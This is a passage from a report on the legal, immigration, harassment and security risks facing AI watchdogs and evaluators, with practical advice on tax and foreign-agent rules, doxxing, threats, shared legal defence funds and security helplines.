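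No public report appears to show that a US agency has opened a tax or foreign-agent investigation of an AI watchdog or independent evaluator, though a confidential investigation could exist. In the nearest case, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department in late 2024 to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent. Cruz cited an AI safety conference the centre had co-hosted in San Francisco and its comments to the US government, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's list *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*.

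### How a tax investigation works

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has gone further against left-leaning groups in general. In November, The New York Times reported, citing a memo, that the agency had opened at least four criminal investigations in a campaign that began after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 (Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026)). The pages the reporters saw did not name the groups.

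In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drawing up a plan to revoke the tax exemptions of some left-leaning nonprofits, and wanted to finish much of it before the midterm elections. Democratic senators demanded an explanation in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. That ban may not cover a presidential directive against a whole category of groups, because such a directive names no particular taxpayer. Earlier in the year the head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, told senators that the agency had "never" acted on Trump's remarks about opponents.

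The IRS also has ordinary reasons to look at charities. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026) describes three tools. In a compliance check, staff review the forms a nonprofit has filed. The group can decline to take part, but that may lead to an audit. In an audit, agents can examine its books and question its officers and staff. Campaigning for a candidate, exceeding the limits on lobbying, or using the charity to benefit private individuals can also lead to an audit. Lying to the IRS or obstructing it can lead to a criminal investigation, in which agents may use surveillance, subpoenas and search warrants. Marquez notes that audits and criminal investigations are relatively rare.

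The IRS normally begins an audit with a letter that gives the year under review and lists the documents the agent wants. After interviews, and sometimes a visit, the agent writes a report. The IRS may change nothing, give advice, charge tax, reclassify the group or propose to revoke its exemption. The group generally has 30 days to appeal within the agency, and after a final revocation it has 90 days to go to court. If the group lost its exemption, donors could no longer deduct their gifts and private foundations would have to supervise their grants much more closely, so many funders would probably stop giving.

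Lobbying is the easiest risk for a watchdog to control. Under the default legal standard, which is vague, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, but a charity may file a one-page form to have a spending limit apply instead. For the $600,000 group, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 and 15% of the rest, or $115,000 a year. Staff should record the hours they spend on bills. They should also avoid supporting or opposing candidates, including through AI policy scorecards that praise or condemn them at election time.

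To prepare, the office manager keeps the exemption letter, tax returns, board minutes and grant agreements in one folder, separate from investigation files, and the director finds a tax lawyer in advance. Auditors ask for receipts, which is another reason to keep sources out of expense claims. If criminal investigators arrive, staff can politely decline to answer questions until the lawyer is present, but they must not lie or delete anything.

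### When does a critic become a foreign agent?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda, requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department. The principal can be a foreign government, company, foundation or individual. The person must act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and "request" can be read broadly.

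Someone who has to register under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act must do so within ten days, report income and activities every six months, and label the material they distribute. A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison. The act has exemptions, including for some academic work and for some lobbyists for private foreign clients who register under a different law. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it would limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but a new attorney general can change that policy.

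Foreign money alone doesn't make a group a foreign agent. If a British foundation gives a US watchdog $100,000 for AI safety research and the watchdog chooses its own topics and conclusions, the watchdog would usually have no duty to register. It may well have one if the foundation asks it to press Congress for a particular bill and approves its drafts. The grant agreement should say that the watchdog alone controls its findings and advocacy. The watchdog should also refuse in writing any informal requests from the funder, and have a lawyer review any foreign grant that pays for work on legislation. It can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion, but doing so draws attention to the grant.

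A congressional inquiry can harm an organization even if it leads nowhere. In 2018 a House committee investigated whether four environmental groups should have registered, and the inquiry ended when control of the House changed the next year. A House subcommittee also subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, in an inquiry into alleged censorship. Under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, the program lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

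### Visas and deportation

The US government has acted most directly against critics of social media platforms. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. On December 5 the European Commission fined X about $140 million under its platform rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On December 23 he barred five people from the country, accusing them of organized efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing opinions they opposed.

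One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk of penalties in 2024. The others worked for nonprofits: Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for disinformation risk; and Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued.

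The government's argument is strongest for Breton, because a foreign official who threatens fines can change what Americans are able to read, and governments have wide power over who enters their countries. The argument is weaker for Ahmed, whose group could only publish research and urge platforms and advertisers to act on it.

Ahmed also had the most to lose, because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident and his wife and child are US citizens. Rubio had found him deportable on December 19 without telling him beforehand. A judge temporarily blocked his detention on December 25. The following September another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his lawsuit. *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports her view that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her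 without power to hear them. That ruling was probably a July decision that a Palestinian activist's case belonged in immigration court, described in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* (Sundaram, 2026). Preska left that protection in place for five business days, and Ahmed's group asked her to extend it.

A coalition of researchers did better by challenging the policy itself. In U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), Judge James Boasberg found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it punishes one side of a debate. The government had argued that foreigners could raise their objections in their own deportation cases, but Boasberg replied that the coalition holds no visa and could never appear in such a case. On July 14 he suspended the policy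 for everyone, not only the coalition's members, while the case continues. The suspension did not settle Ahmed's position. Reuters reported in September that Preska's ruling had made his detention possible. The two sides were still arguing over the scope of Boasberg's order in the autumn, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

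According to the case record, the policy led some members whom nobody had tried to deport to narrow their research or stop speaking in public, and a few planned to leave the country. The coalition suspended its in-person events in the United States and planned an extra summit in 2026, at considerable cost, to protect members from other countries.

AI groups have reason to pay attention because in a December 2025 cable, the State Department told consular officers to look for work in "compliance, and trust and safety" when they considered H-1B visas, the type many technology workers hold. Some evaluators' staff have similar words on their résumés. Ahmed's group now studies AI too. In 2026 it reported that Grok, the chatbot available on X, had produced three million sexualized images in 11 days. Rubio had already made his finding by then, so that research can't have been the reason for it.

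Before any foreign staff travel, a group should pay for an hour with an immigration lawyer and decide whether someone stuck abroad can keep working and being paid. It should also consider the immigration risk before asking a noncitizen colleague to testify. Boasberg refused to bar the government from using information from the coalition's lawsuit for immigration enforcement because he thought the remaining risk was too hypothetical, but he left the coalition free to ask again.

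### Should critics name their donors?

The best argument for disclosure is that a group can't reasonably demand openness from AI companies while hiding who pays for its own work. Readers discount a drug study if they learn a rival manufacturer funded it, and they may want to do the same with a report on an AI model. OpenAI produced little evidence that rivals were paying its critics, but the possibility is real. Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, invested early in Anthropic. That doesn't show that his grants buy criticism of OpenAI, but readers are entitled to know about the investment.

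But publishing a full donor list can hurt people, and courts sometimes let groups withhold such lists for that reason. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, told law enforcement in a 2025 memo to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists", so donors to groups on the left have some reason to fear appearing on any list. Donors to an AI watchdog may include employees of the company it investigates, and a noncitizen donor might worry about their visa.

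These dangers fall mostly on individuals, but most of the influence comes from large funders. In the $600,000 example, naming the three foundations would disclose the source of 90% of the income without exposing any small donors. It would also reveal little new information, because private foundations must already list their grants in public tax filings. The main drawback is that an angry company or official could find the funders more quickly.

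Naming only institutional donors leaves two gaps. A rich individual can give more than a foundation, and a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity through which people recommend grants) can hide who supplied the money. A group could close most of the first gap by naming anyone who gives more than 5% of its budget ($30,000 in the example) and telling donors about this rule before they give. For smaller or anonymous gifts, an outside accountant could privately check the donor list and confirm that no one who gave more than a stated amount works for, or has a large investment in, an AI company that competes with the ones the group criticizes.

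Rep. Lance Gooden introduced a narrower bill in 2025 that would require think tanks and nonprofits to disclose significant gifts from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office. Most AI watchdogs could easily accept that rule, but it would not require them to disclose money from a rival company.

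## What can an organization do about harassment of its staff?

The staff of a small group are easier to find than its donors because their names are on its reports and website. The group can make staff members' homes harder to find and ensure that nobody has to deal with abuse alone, though it can rarely stop strangers from harassing staff.

### Criticism, smears and threats

Harassers may flood someone with abusive messages, dox them, threaten them or complain to their employer. Some use swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home. In December 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, after a hoax caller reported a hostage-taking at his address.

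The publicly documented harassment of AI's critics has mostly consisted of smears. Acutus, the AI-written site behind the fake reporter "Michael Chen", also targeted John Sherman, who had suggested on his podcast about the dangers of AI that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. According to Model Republic, Acutus named every client of Sherman's video firm, which is unrelated to the podcast, and said it had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. None agreed to comment, though Acutus wrote that one had privately indicated it no longer worked with him. It was fair to criticize the remark, but contacting the clients put Sherman's income at risk.

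It is only partly clear who was responsible for this. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that a vendor appeared to have used Acutus without the group's knowledge and that the group had dropped the vendor. The newsletter Obsolete reports that OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and has not funded it. Nobody has shown who chose Sherman as a target. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Acutus had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it.

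In September a former Anthropic employee's warning about AI went viral, and a wave of posts attacking AI safety groups followed. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, one of them aimed at METR. He found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House drove much of the wave, but people with no known industry ties also posted heavily. Johnston runs a watchdog on the other side of the dispute and searched for accounts that pushed these arguments, so his analysis is better evidence of who was most vocal than of central coordination.

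Much of the hostility toward staff is ordinary political argument. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), for instance, likens AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry and criticizes METR's chief executive for supporting open borders. METR can answer that like any other criticism, but publishing the executive's home address would be harassment. A watchdog that names executives in its own reports will lose credibility if it calls criticism of its own staff harassment.

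### What happened at Stanford

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a disinformation research program with a staff of eight, wound down after a House subcommittee subpoenaed it. House Republicans accused its researchers of helping the government censor conservatives, which the researchers deny. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that the committee's requests also covered undergraduate and graduate students, and that the committee published their names. In AFP's *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'* (2024), Renée DiResta, who managed the program's research, said people had doxxed and harassed students, but she did not say who.

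Trolls called DiResta "CIA Renee". She told AFP that the trolls did not bother her, but that a congressional committee was making the harassment easier by releasing misleading reports and selected sentences.

In addition to the harassment, conservative groups sued the program or its researchers three times, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on their defense. Stanford denied that it had shut the program down because of outside pressure, and said its founding grants would soon run out. Outside pressure and a lack of money could both have contributed, since the program was struggling to raise funds in a hostile climate, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024). Its work on child safety continued under new leadership.

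A small group should take particular care to protect its most junior people. An intern copied into an email thread can end up in a subpoena response and then in a news story, so the group should leave interns out of threads they don't need and ask them whether they want public credit. ASIS International (2026), a professional body for security managers, advises researchers to publish together so that attackers are less likely to single one out. Someone senior still has to answer questions about the report under their own name.

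### How common is it, and who goes quiet?

Harassment is common among people who do similar work, though surveys probably overstate it if victims are more likely to reply. The journal Science asked 9,585 scientists who had published on COVID-19 about harassment. Only 510 answered, and 38% of them reported an attack, according to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment*. If none of the others had been attacked, the true rate would be 2%.

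Surveys with better samples still find high rates of harassment. Pew Research Center surveyed nearly 12,000 US journalists in early 2022, and 19% said someone had threatened them with physical harm in the past year. Elephant in the Lab reports that a representative Finnish study found 30% of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. No comparable survey of AI watchdogs or evaluators seems to exist.

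Some people drop a subject after being harassed. In 2017 PEN America, a writers' organization that defends free expression, surveyed about 230 writers and journalists who had faced online harassment. More than a third had avoided certain topics because of it. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 641 women in 119 countries between August and November 2025, most of them journalists or activists. Because of online violence, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. Among the journalists, 45% censored themselves on social media, up from 30% in a similar survey in 2020. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and warn that the results don't represent all women in public life.

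Many of the scientists discussed by Elephant in the Lab became more active in public after an attack. *From visibility to vulnerability* (2026), a study of scientists who explain their work to the public, found that almost one in four said attacks did not affect them. But 28% of the women reported feeling personally insecure afterward, compared with 12% of the men. A director who is unaffected by abuse should therefore not assume that colleagues will be unaffected too.

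### Before a report comes out

An organization should start preparing about a month before it publishes a contentious report, because removing staff addresses from the internet takes time. Data brokers collect and sell personal details, and some run "people-search" sites where anyone can look up a home address. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested ways to remove 32 volunteers' listings from 13 of these sites. Opting out by hand removed 70% of the listings within a week. The two best paid services came close to that over four months, but the two worst removed only 6%. Listings often return, so someone should check again every few months. Californians can also use a free state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker, though the law exempts some public records.

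Home addresses are harder to remove from official filings. A US nonprofit corporation must name a registered agent, a person or company that accepts legal papers on its behalf at a public street address. Founders often use their own homes. A commercial agent costs roughly $100 to $300 a year, and a rented mailbox or office can serve as the address on tax returns, invoices and website registrations. Old filings may stay online, though, and even if the organization has an agent, a server can still bring a subpoena addressed to a person to that person's door, as the deputy who served Encode's lawyer did.

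The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, warns that harassers often find photographs and addresses through relatives' accounts, so staff should discuss this risk with the people they live with. The household should agree on where to go if the address gets out. Staff at risk of swatting can call the local police on the non-emergency line and ask them to attach a note to the address. Seattle's police set up a registry for this in 2018. If armed officers arrive anyway, everyone should keep their hands visible and follow instructions. The group can also keep travel plans out of public posts and hotel names off shared calendars.

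The group should also warn funders, board members and the employers of part-time staff that they may receive complaints. A short note with the publication date and the director's phone number is enough. If Sherman's clients had received one, they would at least have known whom to call before deciding what to do.

Nobody seems to have tested most of these measures in controlled studies. The measures cost little, though, and PEN America and Front Line Defenders recommend many of them based on long experience with people under attack.

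### When the abuse starts

PEN America's *Online Harassment Field Manual* advises people under attack to document the abuse and to ask someone they trust to monitor their accounts. In a small group, a colleague can take over the person's public inbox and mentions, pass on only what requires a decision, and keep the log. The colleague should save a message before reporting it, since the platform may delete it. An invented log for the investigator whose report has just accused a lab of releasing a model too soon might look like this:

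| When | What happened | What the colleague saved | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:10 | About 140 posts call the investigator a liar | Links, account names and screenshots of the ten worst | Muted the accounts and did not reply |
| Tuesday, 14:30 | Someone emails her former university and accuses her of fraud | The full email, forwarded by the university | The director called the university and offered it the evidence |
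| Wednesday, 7:45 | A post gives her address and adds "see you Friday" | A dated screenshot, the link and the account name | Called the police, reported the post and paid for a hotel |

The Front Line Defenders *Workbook on Security* suggests judging a threat by asking what exactly happened, whether threats have become more frequent or systematic, what the sender seems to want, who the sender is, and whether the threat is serious. The post on Wednesday gives both an address and a day, so the group should act before it knows who wrote it.

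The group should call the police at once if a threat names a time, place or weapon, or if someone turns up at a home. It should not expect much of an investigation. A quarter of the women Posetti and colleagues surveyed had reported online violence to the police, and only 10% of those said it had led to charges. More than a quarter said officers were reluctant or refused to investigate, and 24% felt that the police blamed them. A report still creates an official record, which can help someone who later asks a court for a restraining order. In California, an employer can seek such an order on an employee's behalf. A lawyer should review false accusations of crime, contact with employers, and any message that mixes a threat with a legal demand.

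The group should seldom answer abuse in public. A reply makes sense when a specific falsehood has reached people whose opinion matters to the group's work, such as reporters or officials. It should be a single statement on the group's own site with the evidence attached. When Johnston looked into Acutus, posts on X had linked to the site only four times. A public rebuttal of the site's article about Sherman would have brought the article more readers, whereas a private letter to Sherman's clients would have reached the people the site had contacted. Exposing the whole operation was still useful because it warned others who might hear from "Michael Chen".

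The person under attack should make as many of these decisions as they want to. Science Media Centre (2025), a New Zealand organization that helps scientists deal with the news media, tells institutions to adapt their plans to the researcher's wishes and not to say "ignore the trolls". Rebekah Tromble, who has interviewed researchers about harassment campaigns, told Inside Higher Ed that the hardest part for almost everyone was feeling alone. She wants universities to set up support teams in advance. A three-person group can name one colleague and one outsider as its support team. Right To Be (2025), an anti-harassment nonprofit, has advertised Expert Voices Together, a free service that gives journalists and researchers under threat one-to-one safety planning and emotional support.

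Paid leave lets someone stop reading abuse without losing income, and it should not count against vacation. A 2002 Cochrane review found that a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and one trial suggested that it made matters worse. So a director shouldn't make the whole staff relive the episode in a meeting. The trial evidence is much stronger for a course of trauma-focused therapy for people whose symptoms persist. At illustrative prices, two weeks' leave on an $80,000 salary, 12 therapy sessions at $150 and five hotel nights at $200 cost about $5,900. If the group sets this money aside beforehand, a frightened employee won't have to wait for the board's approval.

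### Violence against AI companies' staff

People who work for AI companies have also faced threats and at least one serious attack. On April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texas man, with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

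Ellis and colleagues report that a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. These employees need the same protection as a watchdog's staff.

A group should condemn such violence mainly because it is wrong, but also for practical reasons. Insiders won't talk to people they think might endanger their colleagues, and opponents will use an attack against peaceful critics. After the attack on Altman's home, for example, Acutus quickly condemned the advocacy group PauseAI and wrote of "anti-technology extremism" (PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*). RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that apocalyptic warnings can themselves lead unstable people to violence. A watchdog can take this concern seriously and still describe serious risks. It can say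 in its warnings what lawful action it wants, and avoid language that presents individual employees as murderers.

The group also needs a published rule against violence because it may have to disavow people it has never met. An X account called "John Doomer" posed as an AI critic and, two weeks before the attack on Altman, posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Obsolete reports that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked the account to Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future.

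Sometimes the danger comes from an organization's own members. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. RealClearMarkets reports that callers had told police he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill OpenAI employees. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member, and that it had expelled him and warned the police and the companies.

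Screening would probably not have caught a founder, so a group also needs a way to act on what people do after they join. New volunteers should talk to a staff member, give a reference and agree in writing to the rule against violence. These steps may also deter a private investigator posing as a supporter. Someone should moderate the group's chat channels and know whom to call about a threat. The group has little reason to collect company employees' home addresses, and it should never publish them or give volunteers access to them. It should tell volunteers and sources at the start that its promise of confidentiality does not cover plans to hurt someone.

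## What support would make outside scrutiny of AI companies last?

A three-person watchdog may need a media lawyer, someone who can examine a hacked laptop, and enough savings to survive the loss of a grant. It needs the lawyer and the technician only occasionally, so sharing them with other groups makes sense. Savings are harder to share because a funding crisis tends to hit many groups at once. Groups should not share the names of their sources.

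Journalists and human-rights workers have shared lawyers and technicians for years. AI watchdogs can use some of these arrangements, but most are small and selective, and several providers lost their funding in 2025.

### Shared lawyers

Reporters Shield is a US nonprofit that gives member newsrooms legal help in return for an annual fee. A lawyer checks risky stories before publication, answers threatening letters and defends the newsroom in court. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an investigative news outlet, founded Reporters Shield in 2023 with the Vance Center, a pro bono program of the New York City Bar Association.

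Clothilde Redfern, the director of Reporters Shield, explained its membership terms in a 2024 interview with the Global Investigative Journalism Network, *How Reporters Shield Is Protecting Newsrooms from SLAPP Attacks Around the World*. The average fee was $3,500 a year and the minimum was $1,000. For most members, this covered up to $500,000 of legal costs but no damages if they lost. A member paid the first $250 to $1,000 of each claim, up to four times a year. *We can't have a lightning strike kill our business* (Granger, 2026) reports the same average fee in September 2026. The European Correspondent, a news outlet with 200 reporters, had raised €7,000 from its readers for three years of membership.

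By the time of Redfern's interview, Reporters Shield had about 30 members and had defended three of them in court. Delfi Estonia, a news publisher, later won in the first court against a claim for more than €400,000 over an investigation into a political donor's influence. Reporters Shield paid its lawyers, and an appeal is pending (Editor and Publisher's *Your reporting is solid. Can you afford to defend it?*). The $500,000 limit would be ample for most subpoenas but would last 20 days in a fight as costly as the one between X and Media Matters.

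According to USAID's *Reporters Shield Fact Sheet* (2023), Reporters Shield members must be legally registered organizations that focus on news, public-interest or investigative reporting, keep opinion separate from news, and are free of political and commercial influence. The Midas Project would have a reasonable case for joining because it publishes investigations such as *The OpenAI Files*. Encode would have a weak case because it works mainly on legislation. METR publishes technical assessments, which may or may not count as reporting. Reporters Shield lets members keep their membership private, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI watchdog has joined. The fact sheet describes a defense against defamation suits, so an applicant should ask in writing whether membership also covers third-party subpoenas and claims over trade secrets or breach of contract.

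Media Defence, a British charity, pays for or finds lawyers, at no charge, for journalists, bloggers, fact-checkers and news outlets who face legal action over their reporting. It reports a successful or partly successful outcome in 73% of its cases (*Apply for case support*), though it chooses which cases to take. In 2024 it took on a record 228 new cases, and it supports about 700 at any time in more than 100 countries (*Press Freedom Is at Risk*). Some of its clients are in prison, so an American nonprofit that receives a civil subpoena would probably be a low priority.

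The United States has other sources of free help. Lawyers for Reporters, another Vance Center program, served about 300 organizations in its first five years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The Intercept (2025) relaunched its Press Freedom Defense Fund to help newsrooms and reporters facing serious legal threats. Radio Free's *New emergency fund supports US journalists at risk* (2026), a statement from the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes a network of five press-freedom groups that train journalists and refer them to vetted providers. All of these exist for journalists, so a watchdog should apply with its published investigations, not its policy papers.

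AI safety funders could copy the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms and has engaged the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to provide them with legal services (American Journalism Project's *Building legal resilience across our portfolio*). With one grant to a legal nonprofit, a foundation could fund lawyers for every watchdog it supports, and those lawyers would already know each group's files when a legal problem arose.

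### A defense fund for thirty AI groups

Reporters Shield could not run on its fees alone, so donors bear most of the risk. Thirty members paying $3,500 each bring in $105,000 a year, about a fifth of the $500,000 that one member may claim. INN's *Reporters Shield*, a page for members of the Institute for Nonprofit News, puts the shared fund at $15 million, enough for 30 claims at that limit.

The same arithmetic would apply to a separate fund for AI watchdogs and evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 groups join, each has a 10% chance of a legal attack in any year, and the average case costs $50,000. The fund should expect three cases a year, costing $150,000, or $5,000 per member. If running the fund costs another $45,000 a year, the annual fee rises to $6,500 per member.

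The fund's members criticize the same few companies, so an event that makes an attack on one member more likely also makes attacks on the others more likely. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits over a single lawsuit. If attacks were unrelated, seven or more of the 30 members would need help in the same year only about once every 39 years.

| | Ordinary year | One company targets seven members |
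|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 | 9 (the seven, plus two unrelated) |
| Legal costs | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Fees available for cases | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Shortfall | $0 | $300,000 |

If such a campaign came once every five years, spreading the extra $300,000 over those years would raise each member's annual fee by $2,000, to $8,500. That would be enough on average, but if the campaign came in the first year, the fund would be $240,000 short. A donor would have to supply a starting reserve, and $300,000 would be less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

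Sharing legal work would also make the reserve last longer, since seven nearly identical subpoenas don't need seven separate sets of research. If every case after the first cost half as much because the lawyers shared their drafts, the seven would cost $200,000 instead of $350,000, and the shortfall would shrink to $150,000. The lawyers would need a written common-interest agreement so that sharing drafts did not forfeit attorney-client privilege. One lawyer could not safely represent all seven groups, since a group that had taken money from Elon Musk and a group that hadn't might want to give the court different answers.

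The fund could also promise every member the first $15,000 before anyone received more. That would cover the objection letter and the negotiations, and many subpoenas go no further. Nine cases would cost $135,000, which an ordinary year's fees would cover. The fund should exclude disputes that a group already expects when it joins, or groups would wait for a lawyer's letter before paying.

Covering AI groups in the same legal defense fund as local newspapers and environmental campaigners would help most, because no single company has a reason to sue them all. A watchdog that qualifies for Reporters Shield is therefore probably better off joining it than starting a new fund. A specialist fund makes more sense for the evaluators and lobbying groups that Reporters Shield is likely to turn away.

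### Technical help

Access Now's Digital Security Helpline is the easiest technical service for an AI watchdog to use. It is free and open around the clock, and its *Helpline Terms of Service* (2025) cover researchers and civil-society organizations. Staff can secure a hijacked account, examine a phishing message or look for spyware. They first check who is asking, because impostors try to use the helpline to get into other people's accounts.

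The helpline's terms also let it share personal details with technology companies when solving a problem requires it, so a group that investigates Google should ask about this before reporting a hacked Gmail account. A group can't mention the helpline's technical advice in public, even in a court filing, without written consent. A watchdog that wants to publish proof of a break-in should get that consent early.

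Mohammed Al-Maskati, the helpline's director, told Kriesel in *Digital security for dangerous times* that his team of 25 serves the whole world. A full preventive review can take six or seven months. During protests and an internet shutdown in one country, requests reached 50,000, and the team could not help everyone. Groups should therefore contact the helpline before they have an emergency.

Amnesty International's Security Lab checks phones and computers for spyware without charge. It doesn't offer general training or technical support, and it may not answer a request that doesn't clearly come from civil society (Amnesty International's *Get help for digital security threats*). An evaluator with a technical-sounding name should therefore say in the first sentence of its request that it is a nonprofit. Citizen Lab has the most extensive record of investigating attacks on activists and describes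 its mission as "counterintelligence to civil society" (Citizen Lab's *Who We Are*). But it chooses cases partly for what they can teach, so a group can't rely on it for help with every incident.

A group can try a university cybersecurity clinic for routine work. At these clinics, supervised students advise local organizations. Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) counts more than 60 clinics in eight countries, which have helped over 900 organizations. Students usually write risk assessments and policies and don't run a client's network, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Clinics Create Online Defense for the Public Good*. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has helped pay for the clinics (Inland Cyber Defense Clinic). A group that scrutinizes Google can still use one to check its backups and login settings, but it should keep students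 away from the laptop that holds source material.

### Help for insiders, and an office to borrow

Whistleblower organizations mainly serve employees rather than watchdogs. Besides the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an employee can go to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit law firm that represented Frances Haugen after she disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. Psst, another US nonprofit, lets an insider leave a concern in an encrypted "safe" and wait to see whether colleagues report something similar. A watchdog can refer a source to one of these groups for free, which gives the source an adviser with no stake in the story.

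A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes a small project under its own legal status. It receives the grants, runs the payroll, files the tax forms and typically keeps 5% to 10% of the project's income. At 8%, a project with $120,000 a year would pay $9,600, less than a part-time bookkeeper would cost. One sponsor, Ashgro, has specialized in AI safety projects. But the project becomes subject to the sponsor's board, and a company can subpoena the sponsor for financial records. A sponsor can also close. In early 2024, the Open Collective Foundation told the more than 600 groups it hosted that it would shut down by the end of the year.

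The following table judges, from the helpers' published rules, who would probably get in. The helpers decide case by case.

| Helper | Price | Watchdog that publishes investigations | Independent evaluator | Lobbying group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters Shield | About $3,500 a year | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Media Defence | Free | Possibly, if sued over its reporting | Unlikely | Unlikely |
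| Access Now's helpline | Free | Yes, after vetting | Probably, if a nonprofit | Probably |
| Amnesty's Security Lab | Free | If it suspects spyware | If it suspects spyware | If it suspects spyware |
| University clinic | Usually free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiscal sponsor | 5% to 10% of income | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits on lobbying |

Evaluators and lobbying groups can get technical help about as easily as watchdogs can, but no provider in the table clearly offers them a lawyer. Legal help is the gap AI funders could most usefully fill.

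### When the helpers lose their money

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most US foreign aid, saying that much of it did not serve American interests, and later closed USAID, which distributed most of that aid. The freeze held up an estimated $268 million in agreed grants for independent media in more than 30 countries (GIJN's *The USAID Crisis and Funding the Future of Independent Media*). OCCRP, the co-founder of Reporters Shield, lost access to 29% of its operating budget for the year and laid off a fifth of its staff, according to ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025).

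Al-Maskati says at least six security help desks also disappeared, and their staff asked Access Now to take over unfinished cases. Organizations that survived often cut their own IT staff first, along with paid email security and web hosting, so more of them needed outside help just as less was available. Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* reports that Britain, France and the Netherlands were also planning to reduce aid.

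Access Now takes no US government money for its programs, but the cuts to US foreign aid still affected it. Al-Maskati explains that a foundation that used to give its helpline $200,000 might now give $100,000 and send the rest to a group that had lost all its funding. The helpline froze hiring. An AI watchdog that has never received foreign aid could therefore wait longer for help from a helpline like this one.

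Critics of shared services can use this evidence to argue that thirty groups relying on one helper will fail together. Shared services also attract attackers. HURIDOCS (2026), a nonprofit that makes software for storing human-rights evidence, reports that attackers flooded its servers with traffic in early 2025, disrupting several users' public sites. SocialTIC's *Risks, threats and mitigations for forensic labs supporting Human Rights Defenders* treats the laboratories that examine activists' phones as targets themselves. A defense fund's membership list would interest any company that wanted to identify its critics.

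The organizations that run shared services also decide who deserves help. In IJNet's *How Reporters Shield protects outlets from strategic lawsuits*, Reporters Shield's Peter Noorlander said that outlets practicing "attack journalism" would not meet its ethical standards. The rule is reasonable, since a fund that defended careless accusations would soon run out of money and credibility. But companies often describe their harshest critics that way. Access Now can also refuse requests that threaten its reputation. If a fund turned away an unpopular group, the group would lose its lawyer, and the company it had criticized could use the refusal against it.

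These objections are good reasons to design shared services carefully, but a small group that goes without them still depends on one or two funders, and when it receives a subpoena it has 14 days to find a lawyer on its own. A fund can publish its criteria, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the staff, and keep its membership list with its lawyers. Members can use different organizations for different services, so that losing a fiscal sponsor doesn't also mean losing their lawyer and web host.

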